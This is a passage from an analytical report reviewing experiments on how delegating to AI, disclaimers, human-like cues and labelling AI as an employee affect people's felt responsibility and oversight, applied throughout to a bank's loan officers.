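At the end of study 1, Köbis and colleagues asked participants to rate on seven-point scales how responsible they felt for their choices, how guilty they felt about the bonus and how much control they had had. The later studies included similar questions about guilt and responsibility. The researchers treated the answers as exploratory and found no clear interpretation of them.

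Any difference in responsibility ratings would be hard to interpret because participants answered the questions after choosing whether to cheat, and someone who has just cheated has a reason to play down their responsibility. About 85 per cent of the dial users had cheated, compared with 5 per cent of those who reported for themselves, so comparing average ratings would mix the effect of the dial with the effect of having cheated.

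### Responsibility when people work with AI

Two German dissertations offer more direct evidence on how responsible people feel. *Understanding the AI responsibility gap* (Kares, 2025, Saarland University) uses three studies to examine when people offload responsibility to AI, meaning that they see themselves as less answerable for the result.

Kares, Hannig and Langer (2026) gave 40 professional software developers a programming task. Those who received advice on writing prompts performed worse than those who didn't. With or without the advice, developers reported less responsibility and control when they used ChatGPT, and they processed information less actively. Over 13 weeks, 18 psychology graduate students received training in ChatGPT and completed writing and data analysis tasks with and without it. All three measures were also lower when the students used ChatGPT.

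Both samples are small, and the comparison is between using ChatGPT and not using it, so it can't show whether typed instructions affect people's sense of responsibility more or less than rules or a slider would. The results still give a bank reason to doubt that a course in prompt writing would restore its officers' sense of responsibility.

Kares's second study used a simulated medical diagnosis to examine possible reasons for offloading, including trust in the AI, disclaimers and human-like design. The third varied how trustworthy the system was and how much of the task it automated, to test whether perceived control and information processing explain the link between trust and responsibility. Kares concludes from the three studies that offloading depends on how much control people perceive, how actively they engage with the output and how much they trust the AI. The dissertation's abstract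 does not report whether disclaimers or human-like cues raised or lowered felt responsibility.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Hüholt (2026) reports two experiments with more than 5,600 participants. They could choose between two donations themselves or delegate the choice entirely, to another participant in some groups and to an AI in others. One donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and the other would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants stood to gain no money and wrote no instructions.

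The larger experiment used representative samples from Germany and the United States. In it, 27.8 per cent of participants delegated when they could delegate to an AI, compared with 18.3 per cent when they could delegate to a person. Participants then rated how responsible they liked to be, how responsible they felt and how strong a moral obligation they felt. The table shows the average of the three ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

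| Available delegate | Participant decided | Participant delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 3.97 | 3.21 |
| AI | 4.13 | 3.13 |

People who delegated the decision felt less responsible than those who kept it, by 0.76 points when the delegate was a person and 1.00 point when it was an AI. Hüholt describes the effect as stronger for AI, but most of the difference arises because people who kept the decision felt more responsible when the alternative was an AI. Those who delegated to an AI felt only 0.08 points less responsible than those who delegated to a person. Participants also chose whether to delegate, and Hüholt notes that those who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to do so.

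Participants learned almost nothing about how the AI decided, so they could also judge its ability in whatever way suited them. Among those who could delegate to it, the average rating of AI's ability to make such decisions was 2.63 out of 5 when the donation was hypothetical and 2.81 when it was real. Among those who could delegate only to a person, the rating was 2.47 in both cases. Hüholt takes this as a sign that people think better of an AI when that helps them justify passing on a hard choice. The difference is small, but real donations were assigned at random, so existing opinions of AI are unlikely to explain it.

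The reasons people gave in the first experiment, which had 800 mostly student participants, fit this account. Of the 68 who delegated to the AI, 44 per cent said it would make a better decision and 19 per cent said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, 4 per cent gave the first reason and 44 per cent the second. Wanting to be rid of a decision is awkward to admit, and people who delegate to an AI can say instead that it will decide better.

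### Disclaimers

Many AI products carry a notice that the system can make mistakes and that users should check its output. Such a notice might remind the loan officer that the decision is hers, but it might also have no effect or increase her trust in the system. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of content about finance, medicine and AI, found signs of both problems. Some participants overlooked the standard notices, as people learn to overlook banner ads. Others read an AI disclaimer as a sign that the system was honest and aware of its limits, and trusted it more.

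The study measured trust and perceived accuracy, so it offers only indirect evidence about felt responsibility. If Kares is right that trust affects offloading, a notice that increases trust could work against its purpose. A disclaimer can also shift blame onto people without giving them more control. If a bank prints "the officer is responsible for checking this result" on every screen but still allows only four minutes per file, the officer becomes a moral crumple zone, blamed for errors they had little time to catch.

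If the system offers an explanation instead of a warning, people may not read it. The professionals in the triage study had little time to read explanations, so in two further experiments, with 393 and 492 participants, Hüholt kept the time the same whether or not people opened the explanation. Most people wanted to see it, but they asked for it less often when the AI had made the decision they would have made, as did people who were more concerned with defending their own view. An officer who already wants to refuse an applicant may therefore never read the explanation for a decision she agrees with.

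### Human-like cues

A system can present itself as a plain form or as a named assistant that chats and expresses sympathy. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo's findings suggest that the assistant may weaken the officer's sense of agency. It is less clear whether the officer also feels less responsible.

In Hüholt's experiments on human-like design, with 624 participants in total, people preferred a conversational system to show warmth and empathy for tasks they considered human-like, and wanted less of either for computer-like tasks. In an analysis of 5,394 prompts, ChatGPT adapted its style to the task, but not in line with these preferences. Human-like tasks themselves led people to see more of a mind in ChatGPT, yet they trusted it less with those tasks. Designers therefore can't assume that people will trust a friendlier system more or hand it more responsibility.

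Wanting to delegate a decision may also lead people to see a mind in the AI, because seeing one makes it easier to delegate. In the donation experiment, people who could delegate to an AI rated its capacity for feelings slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical.

Many studies in this area measure the responsibility people attribute to others. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, asked participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility in cases such as a student copying a wrong answer. One party can rise in such a ranking only if another falls, but the student could blame the developer without feeling less responsible herself. The same distinction between attributed and felt responsibility applies to job titles such as "AI employee", which are among an organisation's choices about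 roles.

### Design choices and what they cost

The bank can keep a slider and still make the officer state how she wants hard cases treated. Before a new setting takes effect, the software could show her ten real borderline files, such as one for a seasonal worker with eight good months of income, and record her decision on each. If the setting would produce a different result, she would have to change the setting or her decision. This would make it much harder to want a result without saying so. Each change of setting would take perhaps an hour, and ten files can't represent every applicant. The exercise also won't stop someone who is willing to put an unfair rule in writing, as a quarter of the participants with rules were. None of these studies tested whether it increases felt responsibility. If the risk team can ignore her answers, it becomes another pseudo-choice.

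When a typed instruction has more than one reasonable meaning, the system could ask the officer which one she intends. "Be careful with seasonal workers" might mean checking their documents or refusing more of them, and she would have to choose. The questions would interrupt her work, and if they come too often, she will probably click through them as the software developers clicked through permission requests.

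Changing the labels is easier. The bank could relabel the "prudent" end of the slider "refuse more people who would have repaid" and the other end "lend to more people who will default". Engelmann and colleagues' result suggests that such wording can influence behaviour where a factual explanation does not. But loaded words can steer people as well as inform them, so the bank has to describe the harm at both ends equally plainly. Otherwise officers will favour whichever end sounds kinder. Blunt labels could also make an officer feel guilty about a trade-off that the bank has already settled.

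In *Tempted to cheat?*, a Max Planck Institute for Human Development interview about the die-roll research, Köbis recommends keeping records of what people delegated and limiting instructions that consist only of a goal, especially in sensitive fields such as finance. Limits would make the bank somewhat less flexible, because a good goal can cover cases that no rule-writer foresaw. Records are easy to keep, but Rahwan points out in the same interview that one can't tell from a log containing "maximize my profit" whether the user meant it innocently.

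Köbis and colleagues also recommend always leaving people the option of doing the task themselves, or making this the default. In studies 3 and 4, 74 per cent of participants said they would prefer to do similar tasks themselves in future. At the loan desk, this would mean letting the officer take any file out of the automated queue and decide it unaided. These decisions would take longer, and they would be worse wherever the system is more accurate than the officer.

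A warning about a particular fault is likely to be more useful than a disclaimer shown on every file. A warning such as "The system read this income from a payslip covering two weeks" gives the officer something to check, and it appears only on files where it applies. However, the bank has to know which faults to look for, and officers may take the absence of a warning as proof that a file is sound. A plain, tool-like screen is the safer choice while the effect of human-like cues on responsibility remains untested, although it is somewhat less comfortable for officers who have to discuss a case with the system at length.

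The bank could also publish the system's measured accuracy on the kinds of file the officer handles, which makes it harder to hold convenient beliefs about what the system can do. But a high figure may also make her feel less involved, as Douer and Meyer's experiments suggested.

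## Replacing a human colleague with a machine

Suppose the bank had two officers read every file, then replaced one of them with the scoring system. The remaining officer might feel more responsible, because nobody is left to share the blame. Or she might feel less responsible, if she trusts the system more than she trusted her colleague. The bank loses a human check either way, and the loss is worse if the remaining officer also becomes less careful.

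### Sharing responsibility with other people

When several people could act, each tends to feel less responsible than they would alone. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané described it in 1968 to explain why people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present.

Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, review later experiments on the effect. In one, groups of two to eight people completed a task and then divided 100 points of responsibility among the members. People in larger groups gave themselves fewer points, partly because an equal share falls from 50 points in a pair to 12.5 in a group of eight. In another experiment, 26 per cent of people chose the selfish option when they decided alone how to split money with someone else, while 65 per cent chose it when it required two people to agree.

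Diffusion of responsibility seems to start before a bad result, rather than being simply an excuse people make afterwards. *Losing Control in Social Situations* describes a live game in which players reported a weaker sense of agency when a co-player was present, however many points they had lost. If they had been looking for someone to blame, their sense of agency should have dropped more after heavy losses.

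A machine might have the same effect as a co-player. People apply many social rules to computers, including politeness, and according to *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?*, a robot's presence can lower the sense of agency as a person's does. But a machine can't choose freely or suffer from blame, which may make it a poor partner to share guilt with. In *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors*, an experiment on medical and financial advice with 806 participants, people saw human advisers as more responsible than algorithmic ones, which made them more inclined to choose a human. Kirchkamp and Strobel used similar reasoning to predict that people would feel more responsible, and guiltier, when deciding with a computer than with another person.

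### A game with real money

They tested the prediction in 2016 on 399 participants, mostly students, at the University of Jena. Decision-makers chose between two ways of paying themselves and a recipient who had no say. The equal split gave everyone 10 euros, while the unequal split gave each decision-maker 12 euros and the recipient 2.

Some participants decided alone, and others decided in pairs, where the unequal split went ahead only if both chose it. In a third group, a computer made one of the two decisions. Participants knew that it chose the unequal split as often as people had in an earlier session, so it was as predictable as a person. The participant it replaced was still paid like a decision-maker but had no influence.

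Before learning the result, decision-makers rated how responsible and how guilty they would feel if the unequal split went ahead. They rated their partner's responsibility on a separate slider. The table shows the differences between groups in points out of 100, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Rating | Deciding alone, compared with a human partner | Computer partner, compared with a human partner |
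|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility for the outcome | +14.1 (7.6 to 20.5) | −2.4 (−8.9 to 4.2) |
| Own responsibility for the recipient's payment | +5.5 (−4.0 to 15.1) | −3.1 (−13.7 to 7.5) |
| Own responsibility for the other player's payment | Not applicable | +18.7 (6.6 to 30.8) |
| Own guilt | +5.0 (−6.1 to 16.1) | +0.9 (−10.4 to 12.2) |

Sharing the decision with a person made people feel less responsible for the outcome. Replacing that person with a computer did not significantly change how responsible for the outcome or how guilty they felt. With only about 60 decision-makers in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but a rise of more than about 4 points in responsibility for the outcome is unlikely. The interval for guilt is too wide to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

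The only clear increase was in how responsible people felt for the other player's payment, probably because that player could no longer protect their own interests in the computer group. A loan officer might likewise feel more responsible for a former colleague if the bank kept his name on its letters after the system took over his work.

People also rated the computer about 15 points less responsible than a human partner, but they did not make up the difference by rating themselves more responsible.

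The experiment has two weaknesses. Participants who chose the equal split rated their responsibility for an unequal split that their choice had already prevented. The reported result also changed between versions. In the abstract of a conference paper with the same title, Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported a strong effect on felt responsibility but did not specify which groups differed. They may have meant the difference between deciding alone and deciding together, which also appears in the 2018 results.

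### Imagined lending errors

In the four studies of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, people took more responsibility when their partner in an imagined loan team was an AI than when it was a human colleague. The 1,801 participants, recruited online, read that an investigation had found the two-member team responsible for an error, but were not told which member had caused it.

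Participants used a slider to divide 100 points of responsibility between two team members. In some studies they imagined being on the team themselves, and in others they judged an employee. The table shows how many points went to the participant or to that employee.

| Study | Error | Whose responsibility | Partner is an AI | Partner is a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discrimination | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
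| 2 | Falsified financial information | An employee's | About 65 | 51.4 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 | Loans that clients could not repay | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 | Discrimination | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| 4 | Discrimination | An employee's | 64.1 | 55.1 |

Participants who imagined a human colleague always took less than half of the responsibility, as people usually do when a failure has no clear cause. Imagining an AI partner instead weakened this tendency in study 1 and reversed it in studies 3 and 4. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference in study 2.

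Studies 2, 3 and 4 tested possible explanations for the effect. In study 2, participants also divided autonomy between the two team members, giving the employee about 70 points when the partner was an AI and 53 when it was a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for about 44 per cent of the effect on responsibility. Study 3 tested whether AI threatens employees' self-worth and so prompts them to admit mistakes, but found no evidence of this. In study 4, participants saw less of a mind in the AI than in a colleague, for example less ability to tell right from wrong, but this did not explain the effect either.

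The rating scales gave autonomy an advantage over mind in this comparison. Participants rated autonomy and responsibility on the same kind of slider, with the same two parties at the ends, so a tendency to push sliders towards the human would have linked the two ratings. They rated mind only for the partner, on a separate scale from 1 to 7. The autonomy test also concerned a fictional employee, so it doesn't show why people took more responsibility themselves.

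None of the studies was preregistered, and study 1's result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.036), though the later effects are larger and much clearer. Nobody in these studies read a loan file or had an actual partner, so the results show what people expect to feel, or think they ought to feel, after an error at work.

### Judging someone else who used a machine

Other experiments measured only the responsibility that observers attribute to someone. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read about a driver approaching a junction in poor visibility while another car had priority. The driver's AI assistant was on or off, and the story ended with a crash or a near miss. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible for a crash when the assistant was on, and 43 points less responsible for avoiding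 one. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or just vibrated the steering wheel. Most participants described the assistant as a tool, but still gave it some of the responsibility.

Longin and colleagues then told 194 other people the same crash story, but with an ordinary warning device and no mention of AI. The driver's responsibility rating was 17 points lower when the device was on. They report this difference as not significant (p = 0.16), but their interval for it runs from about 6 to 29, which excludes zero. It is fairly clear that observers hold a driver somewhat less responsible when an AI assistant is working, but less clear that an ordinary device has no such effect.

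In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), decision-makers could keep 100 points or keep 60 and give 40 to a charity. Some of them first read advice, written by GPT-4 or by a person, that recommended one of the two options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices. They could spend up to 20 points of their own money on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

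| Advice before a selfish choice | Points spent on punishment: AI adviser | Points spent on punishment: human adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Be generous | 6.03 | 6.21 |
| No advice | 5.41 | 5.41 |

The last row describes a single group, which had no adviser. Observers were more lenient when a selfish person had followed advice and harsher when the person had ignored it, but whether the adviser was a human or a machine made no significant difference. They did hold selfish people about 2 points out of 100 more responsible for following an AI's advice than a human's, a difference that Leib and colleagues treat as exploratory.

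These findings concern how an applicant or auditor might see the bank's officer. Outsiders judging imagined lending errors gave the employee 9 to 14 points more when the colleague was an AI. An officer whose colleague is replaced by an AI may therefore face more blame from others, even if she feels no different.

### How the results fit together

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies comes from what they compared the machine with. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had a machine's help with one who had none, and Kares compared developers working with and without ChatGPT. Responsibility fell in both cases. It stayed the same or rose in the dictator game and the lending scenarios, which compared a machine with a human colleague. The Jena study made both comparisons, and people with a computer partner felt roughly 16 points less responsible than those who decided alone,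 but about as responsible as those with a human partner. An officer who has always worked alone may therefore feel less responsible when the bank gives her a system, while one who loses a colleague to the same system may not.

She may also become less attentive. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had marked the ones it found. The robot missed five defects near the end. Students working alone found 4.2 of them on average, and those checking after the robot found 3.3, although both groups examined almost all of every board. So the bank couldn't detect this kind of inattention by checking whether the officer had opened every document. The experiment had no group that checked after a human, so it can't show whether a colleague would have made people just as inattentive.

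The sliders might explain why the lending scenarios and the game disagree. The comparison can't, since both set a machine against a person. Suppose an officer gives herself and a human colleague 60 points each on separate scales. If an AI replaces him and she rates it 15 points lower, as the players in Jena did, she gives herself 60 and the AI 45. Asked to divide 100 points between them, she would now give herself 57 instead of 50, although she feels exactly as responsible as before. This 7-point increase is as large as the effect in study 1 and would be most of the effect in studies 3 and 4. Leib and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own results, because the small difference between advisers appeared when observers had to divide responsibility but not when they punished the decision-maker alone. The support from Jena is weaker, since the gap between players' ratings of themselves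 and their partner was not significantly larger when the partner was a computer (p = 0.13).

People may also be poor at predicting how responsible they would feel with a machine partner. After the game, Kirchkamp and Strobel asked players who had decided with another person to imagine a computer in that person's place. On average, they expected to feel more responsible (p = 0.026), but players who had actually decided with a computer did not feel more responsible. This single experiment shows the same pattern as the two sets of studies. It isn't conclusive, because the question invited people to contrast the two situations, and players who had decided with a computer did not expect to feel less responsible for the outcome with a person.

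The game and the lending scenarios also differed in how clearly they defined who could decide what. In the game, every player could prevent the unequal split, whoever the partner was. The lending scenarios did not specify who had the final say, and participants may have assumed that the human had it over an AI but not over a colleague. If so, they were responding to extra discretion that they had imagined. A real replacement may instead reduce the officer's discretion, for instance if the new system removes all but one option. Removing options in this way made people feel less responsible in Faas and colleagues' drone experiment.

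A bank officer who feels as responsible working with a machine as she did with a colleague may feel too responsible. Kirchkamp and Strobel made the computer behave just as a person would, but a bank normally buys a system because it is more accurate than the colleague it replaces. The officer's share of the outcome then falls, as in Douer and Meyer's model.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

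The bank could record one officer's recommendations on a set of past files and load them into a program that repeats them. Some participants would review the files with recommendations truthfully described as the officer's, and others with the same recommendations truthfully described as the program's. Half of each group could overrule the recommendations and half could only confirm them. A fifth group would work alone. Five more groups would each read a description of one of these situations and imagine being in it. Everyone would rate their own responsibility. Those with a partner, either the officer or the program, would also rate the partner's responsibility on a separate scale and then divide 100 points of responsibility between the two.

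Each explanation predicts a different result:

- If the slider creates the effect, a machine partner will raise people's share of the 100 points but not their separate rating of themselves.
- If imagining creates it, a machine partner will raise the separate rating only among those who read the description.
- If assumed discretion creates it, the effect will disappear even among the readers, because the description tells them whether they can overrule their partner.

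The lending scenarios were planned for about 130 people per group, enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Ten groups of that size would take 1,300 people. Showing that the effect is larger in one version than in another would take several times as many, so a bank with 40 loan officers would need to recruit outside participants or join with other banks.

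## Setting roles, instructions and labels in the organisation

When a bank replaces one of its two loan officers with a scoring system, it also has to decide how to describe the new arrangement. It could give the system the former officer's place on the organisation chart or list it with the other software. It could warn the remaining officer that the system makes mistakes, remind her of her legal duty, or just explain the screen. These choices may change whose work she thinks she is signing, even though the score stays the same.

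### Calling the system an employee

Some firms describe their AI systems as staff. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources. Thirty-one per cent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said AI agents appear on their organisation's chart of staff or workflows. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass describes a firm that named its agent Kevin, where people ask "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" when something goes wrong.

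Wiles and colleagues then tested the effect of the label in an experiment in January 2026. The final analysis included 813 of the managers. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers received budget reports and the others received job descriptions. One group read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. A second group read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee they supervised, and a third read that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee they supervised. The documents were the same across the three groups.

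Afterwards, managers divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, their leadership and the AI system. They also decided whether to ask for another reviewer. Nearly everyone asked when doing so carried no penalty, so the researchers tied the request to bonus tickets. Managers who asked gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more.

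Across all 813 managers, the AI employee label made no significant difference to any main outcome, but it did make a difference among managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their organisation charts. The figures below come from a preliminary draft of March 2026. Each AI employee figure is the AI tool average plus the estimated effect of the label. The p-values are approximate and are for the difference between the label's effect on these managers and its effect on the other managers.

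| Managers with AI agents on the chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (0–1) | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Planted errors caught | 37% | 30% | 0.03 |
| Asked for another reviewer | 50% | 72% | 0.004 |
| Accountability given to themselves | 51 points | 42 points | 0.06 |
| Accountability given to the AI system | 19 points | 27 points | 0.07 |

The public abstract, in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), describes these results as a 16 per cent fall in error catching and a 44 per cent rise in requests for review. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the version published in July also gives about 16 per cent. In the draft, the 16 per cent fall is in review accuracy, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of their flags that were right.

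Popular accounts often omit that the effect was found in a subgroup, people whose organisations include AI agents on their organisation charts. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, and *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026) gives the same figure for people in general. A bank with no AI agents on its chart would wrongly conclude from either account that calling AI an employee is enough to make its officers less careful.

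Researchers who examine enough subgroups will usually find one with a striking result, so it matters whether this study's researchers chose the subgroup before they saw the data. The public registration, Bedard's *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (2026), lists error detection, requests for review, confidence, preferences about governance and attitudes to AI. It mentions neither the organisation-chart subgroup nor the division of accountability, and the full analysis plan is not public. Heil's blog post on a later version of the paper, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), says the split was not the primary one the researchers had registered. The subgroup result is best treated as exploratory until someone replicates it.

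The subgroup was also small. If it included 23 per cent of the 813 managers, only about 60 of its members received each version of the story. The evidence on accountability is the weakest, since neither shift is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Managers also had to divide exactly 100 points, so giving more to the AI meant giving less to a person, as in the lending scenarios with a fixed total.

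Organisations were not randomly assigned to put AI on their charts. Those that had done so were larger, and more of their managers in the study held junior management roles. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, the technology industry or company size could explain the pattern. None reproduced it in full, but company size reproduced part of it. At firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI employee label moved about 5.5 points of accountability to the AI, with no sign of a change in accuracy or requests for review. The partial match with company size makes it harder to argue that the chart itself shifts responsibility.

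### Who starts the work

The three stories differed in more than the label. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had used the tool themselves and had only recently started using it. Those in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had drafted the reports and had been on their team for six months. This second group may have checked less because someone else seemed to have started the work, or because six months on the team made ALEX-3 seem proven.

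The story about the human employee included both details too, and accuracy did not fall there, so they cannot fully explain the drop. Among managers with AI agents on the chart, the estimates for the human label even suggested better accuracy and fewer requests for review. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treated the AI employee neither as a tool nor as a human subordinate. But the story also described the human Alex as a recent hire, and a manager might find six months of service more reassuring in software than in a new colleague.

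Wiles's explanation concerns authorship as much as the label. She told HRD that someone who drafts an email with ChatGPT will probably read it before sending it, "because it has my name at the bottom". A draft from an employee, by contrast, arrives as someone else's work. The bank could therefore let its officer open an application and ask the system for an assessment, instead of asking her to approve a finished refusal. This order of work fits Berberian and colleagues' finding that people felt less agency as the system took over more steps, but nobody has tested the order separately from the label.

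### Asking someone else to check

Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the extra requests for review were "people sort of passing the buck" and that they create work for others. A further review can also protect the person who asks for it, because it "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone", as the researchers write in a passage that Heil quotes from the later version.

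On a kinder reading of the same numbers, many managers in the subgroup were right to want a second reviewer, because the subgroup caught well under half the errors on average. The March draft measures whether each manager's decision to ask for one suited their actual performance. Among managers with AI agents on the chart, the AI employee label improved this match by about 17 percentage points. Part of the improvement may be automatic, because managers who catch fewer errors have more reason to ask. Still, it is hard to call a request irresponsible when the manager making it had missed most of the errors.

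The study did not follow the documents any further, so it can't show whether a second reviewer would have made up for the weaker first review. Earlier research gives some reason to doubt it. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) describes a flight simulation in which crews were as prone as people working alone to accept a system's recommendation without thinking about it, a tendency called automation bias. If the bank lets its officer refer a file to a colleague, it should require her to write down what she has checked and what she is unsure about. The officer then has to look at the file before passing it on, and the colleague has a question to answer.

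### What to call the system and who should own it

Management advice on labels conflicts. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, clear boundaries, regular evaluation and explicit accountability. Wiles and colleagues warn that employee-like framing can weaken oversight. The two positions overlap, however, because Wiles and colleagues also want accountability to be explicit, and Fuller wants people to stay responsible for oversight and risk.

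A bank can follow most of both recommendations. It can write down what the scoring system does, which data it uses and how often someone evaluates it, without giving it a first name, a job title or a box among the staff. The system would appear on the chart under the name of the person who owns it. This takes little effort, though managers who want to present the system as a modern member of the team may dislike it. No experiment has tested whether removing an agent from a chart reverses any damage.

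Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is held responsible if it does something wrong. Applied carelessly, this advice produces a moral crumple zone. If the bank names the loan officer as the system's owner, she will answer for a risk threshold she can't change and software she can't repair. Under the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, the owner should be the head of the team that tests and approves the model, because he can withdraw it or have the supplier correct it.

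Adding the model owner's name brings a different risk, because people tend to feel less responsible when they share a task. The bank can limit this by giving him and the officer separate duties rather than joint responsibility for every decision. The officer would be responsible for checking that the income figure matches the documents, and the model owner for the threshold and any fault that an officer could not reasonably have seen. An auditor reviewing a bad refusal could then work out which of them to ask.

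### Warning people about errors or reminding them of their duty

Kupfer and colleagues compared two instructions in a study of 93 participants, mostly psychology students. The participants imagined being recruiters and used a dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated another because it had not recognised an academic title.

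Kupfer and colleagues used a 3 × 2 design that varied participants' instructions and the display of the AI's assessments. All participants received basic instructions, and one group received only these. A second group also read how the AI evaluated applications, that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A third group also read that data-protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. Half the participants in each group saw a single suitability percentage for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings of education, abilities and personality.

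In the table, an asterisk marks a significant difference from the basic instructions.

| Average result | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.70 | 3.50* |
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2* | 10.5 |
| Seconds spent on chatbot transcripts, second job | 15 | 32* | 18 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
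| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.26* | 4.16 |

The reminder raised felt responsibility but did not significantly increase checking. The warning increased some kinds of checking but did not change felt responsibility. Neither instruction significantly improved the choice of applicants.

The study measured felt responsibility by agreement with a single statement, "I controlled the dashboard's assessment as I felt responsible" for the decision because of data-protection law. The statement combines a feeling, an action and a legal reason, so a participant with the basic instructions who felt fully responsible for other reasons might well have disagreed with it. Only one group had just read about the law, and that group's higher score may partly show that people remembered what they had read. People who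 agreed were also claiming to have checked the assessment because they felt responsible, but the software's logs contain no clear sign of extra checking.

In the second job, the warning led people to spend more time on transcripts of applicants' chats about their personality, although they could find the planted errors only in the profiles. The warned group spent less time on the main profile pages than the group with basic instructions (121 seconds against 234 in the first job), although Kupfer and colleagues describe a tendency towards more checking on every measure. A general instruction to check everything can lead people to look harder in the wrong place, which is another reason for the bank to warn its officers about particular faults.

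People who had read the warning also rated their decisions more highly, but they did not choose better applicants. The higher ratings may reflect their effort, because two of the four statements in the rating were about whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's assessments unchecked.

These results don't show that reminding people of their responsibility is useless. With about 31 people per instruction, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of around 0.7 standard deviations or more. The task was also easy, with every group choosing more than four of the five suitable applicants on average, so there was little room for improvement. Across all participants, those who opened more profile pages chose better, with correlations between .34 and .49, but they may have been more capable to begin with.

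The display made little difference. People who saw a single percentage spent less time on the overview page than people who saw three ratings (106 seconds against 181 in the first job), but they checked about as much elsewhere and chose equally well. Kupfer and colleagues recommend avoiding such heavily condensed scores, which goes further than their results support. People may have spent less time on the page just because a percentage is quicker to read than three ratings.

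An earlier flight simulation suggests a better instruction than either of these. According to Kupfer and colleagues, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system performed better than those who were only told to verify it. The bank could explain to its officers that people tend to stop checking an accurate system, and show them past files where this happened.

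### Answering for the process or for the outcome

People can be held responsible for how a decision turned out (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it (process accountability), and a reminder of responsibility does not specify which. Both kinds can make people more careful, because people who expect to be evaluated put more effort into examining information and justifying their judgements. Wiles and colleagues cite a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock for this finding. Kupfer and colleagues cite studies in which performance improved when people were responsible for the process but not when they were responsible for the outcome.

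They suggest that this could explain why their own reminder did not work, but the explanation doesn't fit well. The reminder told participants that they were responsible for the decision, but it also told them to verify the assessment and expect questions about their reasoning, which is process accountability in almost any sense. They also suggest, more convincingly, that people in experiments expect someone to evaluate them anyway, so all three groups may already have felt accountable.

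Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulations also complicate a simple preference for process accountability. As Kupfer and colleagues describe them, people verified the system more and made better decisions when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions, and accuracy is a kind of outcome. Outcome accountability probably helped here because careful checking in a simulator leads quite directly to more accurate decisions, so a person who wants a good result knows what to do.

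Suppose a bank judges a loan officer by how many of her borrowers default. A refused applicant can't default, so overturning a wrong refusal can only add to that number. Her safest course is to sign every automated refusal. She could feel very responsible for her default figures and still have no reason to check an applicant's payslip. The theoretical model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a similar result, that workers judged by outcomes may rationally delegate too much to AI and check too little.

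Process accountability can fail too, by rewarding the appearance of care. An officer can open every document without checking it well, as the circuit-board experiment by Cymek and colleagues suggests. The reviewer therefore has to ask about her reasons, for example how she knew that the income figure covered a full year. The officer should know in advance that she will be questioned, but not about which files, and the reviewer should ask before anyone knows whether the loan went bad.

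The bank can also hold her accountable for the share of planted errors she catches, which depends directly on her care. She can learn the result the same afternoon, and luck with borrowers does not affect it.

### Workload and targets

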